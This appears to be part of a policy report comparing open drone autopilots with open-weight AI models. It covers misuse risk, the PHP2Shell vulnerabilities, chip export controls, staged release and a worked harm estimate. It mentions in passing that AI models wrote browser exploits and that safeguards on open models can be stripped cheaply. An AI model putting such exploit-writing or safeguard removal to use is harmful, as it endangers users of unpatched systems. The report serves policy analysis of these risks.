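An autopilot cannot injure anyone until somebody installs it in a vehicle. Some model outputs, such as a fake sexual image of a real person, are harmful as soon as they exist or someone shares them. A program that breaks into a browser, like those GLM-5.3 wrote for Firefox, can be used against anyone who has not updated the browser. Biology is closer to the drone case, because someone with a model's advice still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and suppliers may notice a suspicious order.

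Attacks also differ in how many targets they can reach. A small quadcopter can wreck a bomber, but wrecking a hundred bombers would take at least a hundred quadcopters. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can attack thousands of computers with the same program, and a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. Armies can still do great damage with small drones by launching many of them, and these drones may account for most of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys.

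Drone attacks are also easier to learn from than AI misuse. They leave wreckage with serial numbers, and more than two years passed between the first evidence of an Islamic State Phantom drone and the first deaths. An intruder can stay inside a computer network for months without the owner noticing, and doctors might at first mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one. Governments might therefore have less warning before AI misuse became serious.

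### Jamming compared with patching

Myanmar's army responded to rebel drones by buying jammers. The closest equivalent in computer security is a patch, a corrected version of a faulty program. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a free programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, had to issue an urgent patch.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that PHP had contained two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, for more than a decade. Researchers found several bugs in 2024, but these went unrepaired because nobody could turn them into an attack. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, says it found one of the two flaws that year but stalled for months (Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*). Earlier in 2026, a security team called Calif used AI to help build working attacks and warned the foundation.

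The foundation and the researchers then spent months secretly getting patches to the largest web hosts before PHP released them publicly on 21 October. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. For some attackers, AI had only a short lead, if it had one. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. Whittaker thinks these attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the details also leaked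 before the planned announcement, although Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held.

The feared mass break-ins did not follow. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported real attacks but no mass campaign. Whittaker credits the early work with web hosts, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. That is hard to determine because a successful warning and a false alarm can both end with little damage.

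A patch is much easier to distribute than a jammer. Programmers write it once, anyone can copy it for free, and a complete patch stops that particular attack on every server that installs it. In Myanmar, the army had to put a jammer at each base, and rebels with enough money could still get past the jammers.

The weak point of patching is installation. System operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many servers ran outdated versions. On 19 November PHP repaired seven more critical flaws, including one that its October patch had not completely fixed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

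PHP is also a test of the claim that open code is safer because many people inspect it. The faulty code was public for over a decade, but researchers didn't find the flaws until they had better tools, and then few people were available to fix them. Whittaker says bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

Recent estimates put closed models' lead over open models in cybersecurity at four to seven months, and the months that PHP needed are a large part of that. Maintainers would also need the money and staff to fix whatever closed models found before open models caught up.

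### Drone parts compared with AI chips

Governments that could not restrict published autopilots turned to hardware, and they can do the same with AI. AI chips are in some respects easier to restrict than flight controllers. Many factories can build a hobby board around a common processor, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Training also takes many chips, and an order that large is hard to disguise as a hobbyist's. Meta used 3.3 million chip-hours to train its Llama 2 models, which would take one chip more than 370 years or 2,000 chips about ten weeks.

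However, drone parts and AI chips limit different activities. Every one-way attack drone destroys its flight controller, so an army must keep buying more, and a slower supply means fewer attacks. An AI chip lasts for years, and once a developer publishes a model, others can run it on far fewer chips than training required, or rent the computing by the hour.

Chip controls can limit who trains the next model, but they do little about models that are already public. They also work poorly for small computers that run models rather than train them. For example, Nvidia's Jetson computers still end up in Russian drones despite sanctions.

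Restrictions on chips may even encourage companies to publish weights. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Chinese companies have built the best open models. Moonshot was short of computing power for Kimi K3, though nobody has shown how much the American controls contributed. If they did, they gave the company another reason to release the weights and let others run the model. A shortage of drone motors gives programmers no similar reason to publish an autopilot.

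### A decision that hobbyists never faced

Nobody had to decide whether to release ArduPilot in its present form. The version on sale in early 2009 could not keep an aeroplane level by itself. Volunteers added the missing abilities through thousands of small public changes, hardly any of which would have seemed dangerous enough to stop. A regulator who wanted to intervene would have had to pick an arbitrary point in that process.

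Training an AI model costs a great deal of money and produces a complete set of weights that, at first, only the developer holds. The company can test the finished model, release it in stages, offer it only through its own servers or keep it private. Righetti and Boulanin cite OpenAI's releases from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as an example of staged release, which allows time to watch for misuse and add safeguards. ArduPilot's volunteers had no comparable point at which one organisation held the whole product and could still keep it private.

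This is the biggest advantage that AI developers and governments have over the people who faced the same problem with drones, but it does not last long. Several companies in different countries can now reach a similar level of ability within months of one another, and once any of them publishes a model, the others' decisions about whether to release models at that level matter much less. The advantage is greatest for the first model with a dangerous new ability, when there is no public equivalent.

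### An illustrative calculation

Numbers make marginal risk easier to examine, even when they are invented. A simple estimate multiplies four inputs:

$$\text{added harm} = N \times \Delta p \times H \times T$$

Here $N$ is the number of actors who would use the release to do harm, each making one attempt a year, and $\Delta p$ is how much the release raises an attempt's chance of success. $H$ is the average harm from a successful attempt, and $T$ is the number of years until those actors could get an equivalent elsewhere.

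The inputs below are made up and don't describe any real release. Each has a central value, with low and high values in brackets. The results columns show the added harm as one input moves across its range while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Autopilot | Result | Model used for hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 (100–400) | $30–120 million | 2,000 (1,000–4,000) | $12.5–50 million |
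| Added chance of success, in percentage points | 5 (1–15) | $12–180 million | 1 (0.5–5) | $12.5–125 million |
| Harm per success | $2 million ($1–4 million) | $30–120 million | $5 million ($1 million–1 billion) | $5 million–5 billion |
| Years until an equivalent | 3 (1–5) | $20–100 million | 0.25 (0.25–1) | $25–100 million |

At the central values, the autopilot adds 200 × 0.05 × $2 million × 3, or $60 million of harm. The model adds 2,000 × 0.01 × $5 million × 0.25, or $25 million. The model adds less because another developer publishes an equivalent after three months. If that took a year, the model would add $100 million.

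Doubling any input doubles the result, so the input with the widest range affects it most. For the autopilot, that input is the added chance of success. The drone cases support a wide range because the Islamic State could bomb Mosul without free code, while Ukraine's FPV makers benefited from it a great deal. For the AI model, the input with the widest range is the harm per success. A drone's payload limits the damage from one attack, but a flaw in software that runs most websites could cause enormous losses.

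The average cost of past attacks can also be misleading. Suppose one in 1,000 successful attacks costs $4 billion and the rest cost $1 million each. The average is about $5 million, and the rare attack accounts for four-fifths of the total. A developer could study hundreds of attacks without seeing the rare one, and so underestimate the average by a factor of five.

The value of $T$ depends on who makes the decision. One company that withholds its model may gain three months, which would avoid $25 million of harm under the same invented figures. If every developer of open models waited two years, $T$ would be 2 and the avoided harm would be $200 million. An enforceable international rule could therefore achieve much more than one cautious company, though it would be far harder to arrange.

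The formula leaves out the benefits of a release, such as farm surveys and, for people who support Ukraine, the country's defence. It also assumes that a release helps attackers more than defenders. If maintainers used an open model to fix flaws before anyone exploited them, $\Delta p$ could be negative, and publishing it would reduce harm.

### Cronin's argument and its critics

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who directs Carnegie Mellon's institute for security and technology, places drones and AI in a longer history. For most of the twentieth century, governments could limit access to inventions such as nuclear weapons because these were expensive, secret and difficult to develop. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, she calls this a closed technological revolution. The United States then paid for much of the research behind the internet and smartphones, and deliberately shared it from about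 1993. The open revolution that followed gave hobbyists and ordinary consumers technologies that let a small group recruit followers, strike at a distance and combine complex systems, tasks that once required a national army.

The main historical parallel in *Power to the People* (Cronin, 2020) is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel developed for commercial use and which contributed to a worldwide wave of terrorism from the late 1860s. The book also studies the Kalashnikov rifle. Both spread further than some better weapons and explosives did, so technical quality alone does not explain which inventions violent groups adopt. Cronin argues that governments have tried to keep today's equivalents away from individuals and armed groups, but that "their efforts are failing".

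The drone cases fit much of Cronin's argument, but she uses "open" to mean widely accessible, which includes products with secret designs. Dynamite counts as open even though it was a patented commercial product. A DJI Phantom would also count despite its closed software, as would a closed chatbot that anyone can use for a small fee. Her history is a good reason to worry about cheap and capable AI in general, but it does not show that publishing model weights is the main problem.

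In *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation*, Cronin (2023) credits Ukraine's survival partly to its rapid use of open and commercial technology. She warns that others, from criminals to authoritarian regimes, will use the same technology against innocent people.

In a 2021 discussion of Cronin's book, the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that the features Cronin associates with violence, such as low cost and ease of use, also make a technology useful for good purposes (Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*). Rules that ignored this could stop helpful innovation. Avant also thought Cronin relied too much on states, which misuse technology themselves, and neglected arrangements in which companies, researchers and civil groups set rules together.

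Evidence from Myanmar supports Avant's point about states, since an army that had seized power caused most of the civilian drone deaths that ACLED could attribute. ArduPilot's code of conduct is a less encouraging example of private rules, because it applies to the project's developers but not to the armies that use their software. Cronin replied that her book was about non-state groups and did describe abuses by governments. She called for a "middle way" between repression and doing nothing, though a developer cannot tell from that phrase which models to publish.

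Defenders of open AI make a bolder claim than Avant. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that open models can be safer than closed ones because so many people examine them. Nobel and colleagues partly agree. Outsiders can test an open model's answers and report problems that a company's own staff missed. However, they often cannot trace a fault to its cause without the training data. Public inspection can help an honest developer improve the next model, but it does not stop a determined user from removing the current model's safeguards, which can be done for less than $200.

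### Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap

Righetti and Boulanin (2026) propose a four-part roadmap for robotics researchers to reduce misuse without giving up openness. They think closing research indiscriminately would be "very damaging". They treat openness as a matter of degree. A researcher might leave out a few risky details, release a less capable version or give access only to people with a known purpose.

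Education comes first, because most engineering students learn little about dual-use risks. Righetti and Boulanin would teach the subject in ordinary robotics courses, not only in separate ethics classes. Universities could start without an international agreement. Such courses might help students notice risks earlier, but Redmon understood YOLO's military uses and could still do little about them after publication.

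They also propose rewarding risk assessment. Funding bodies could require it, journals could review it, and professional groups could provide checklists or prizes. Their example scoring method rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two, which can mislead. A frequent attack of medium severity scores 6 (3 × 2), while an unlikely catastrophe scores 3 (1 × 3), which counts as low risk in their key. If the catastrophe would do a thousand times as much damage, a scale that stops at 3 hides most of the difference. AI developers need a method that can represent rare but very large harms.

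The third proposal is to moderate the spread of high-risk material. Journals and preprint websites could screen robotics papers, as two preprint sites already do in biology and medicine. Websites that host code could ask people to prove their identity and state their purpose before downloading certain files. Companies that make synthetic genes already check customers this way.

Checks on who may receive the code are hard to combine with free software. Under the GPL, one approved person could legally pass ArduPilot to everyone else, and a ban on doing so could end the code's exclusion from export controls as published software. The checks could work better for model weights that nobody has yet released, provided the approved users were few and careful.

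Righetti and Boulanin also suggest recording real cases of misuse, including the technology and the location. Such records would fill a serious gap in the drone evidence, since nobody knows which autopilots flew most of the drones in Syria and Myanmar. AI developers could share similar records, although those who publish weights see less of what their users do.

Finally, the two propose in IEEE Spectrum that robotics researchers agree on red lines, meaning uses they consider unacceptable. Special licences could then let researchers sue people who cross these lines, blacklist them or deny them updates. The two admit that agreement would be difficult and that the rules might be hard to enforce in court. The drone cases suggest a further problem, because a project that publishes its updates to everyone cannot deny them to one army. The proposal therefore suits companies that sell finished robots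 or access to closed models better than it suits ArduPilot.

### Where people dispute the analogy

Nobel and colleagues question the comparison between open-source software and open-weight models. They prefer the term "open-access AI" because Llama's licence imposes restrictions and Meta has not published its training data. On this view, an open-weight model is more like a free program released without its source code than like ArduPilot.

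The objection is strong for claims about innovation. Hobbyists could take over ArduPilot and keep developing it, but they could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. The objection matters less for a company with enough money to train its own model, as the Chinese developers that overtook Llama did. It also matters little for misuse, since someone can fine-tune a finished model without knowing how Meta trained it.

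Righetti and Boulanin warn that advice from other fields, including generative AI, may not suit robotics, because robots combine physical movement with automated decisions. Lessons from autopilots may likewise not suit generative AI, because they may depend on the cost of aircraft or the range of a radio, neither of which limits a language model.

People also compare AI models to different drone technologies. The House chairmen liken Chinese AI models to DJI's products because both made American users dependent on Chinese suppliers, and that comparison leads to rules about what Americans may buy. Someone worried about misuse would look instead at ArduPilot and Betaflight, where the supplier's nationality hardly matters, and ask what anyone should publish.

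The drone cases are most useful for predicting how people will copy, adapt and repurpose a free technology. They are much less useful for estimating the worst that could happen, because none involved a weapon whose effects could spread from one victim to the next.
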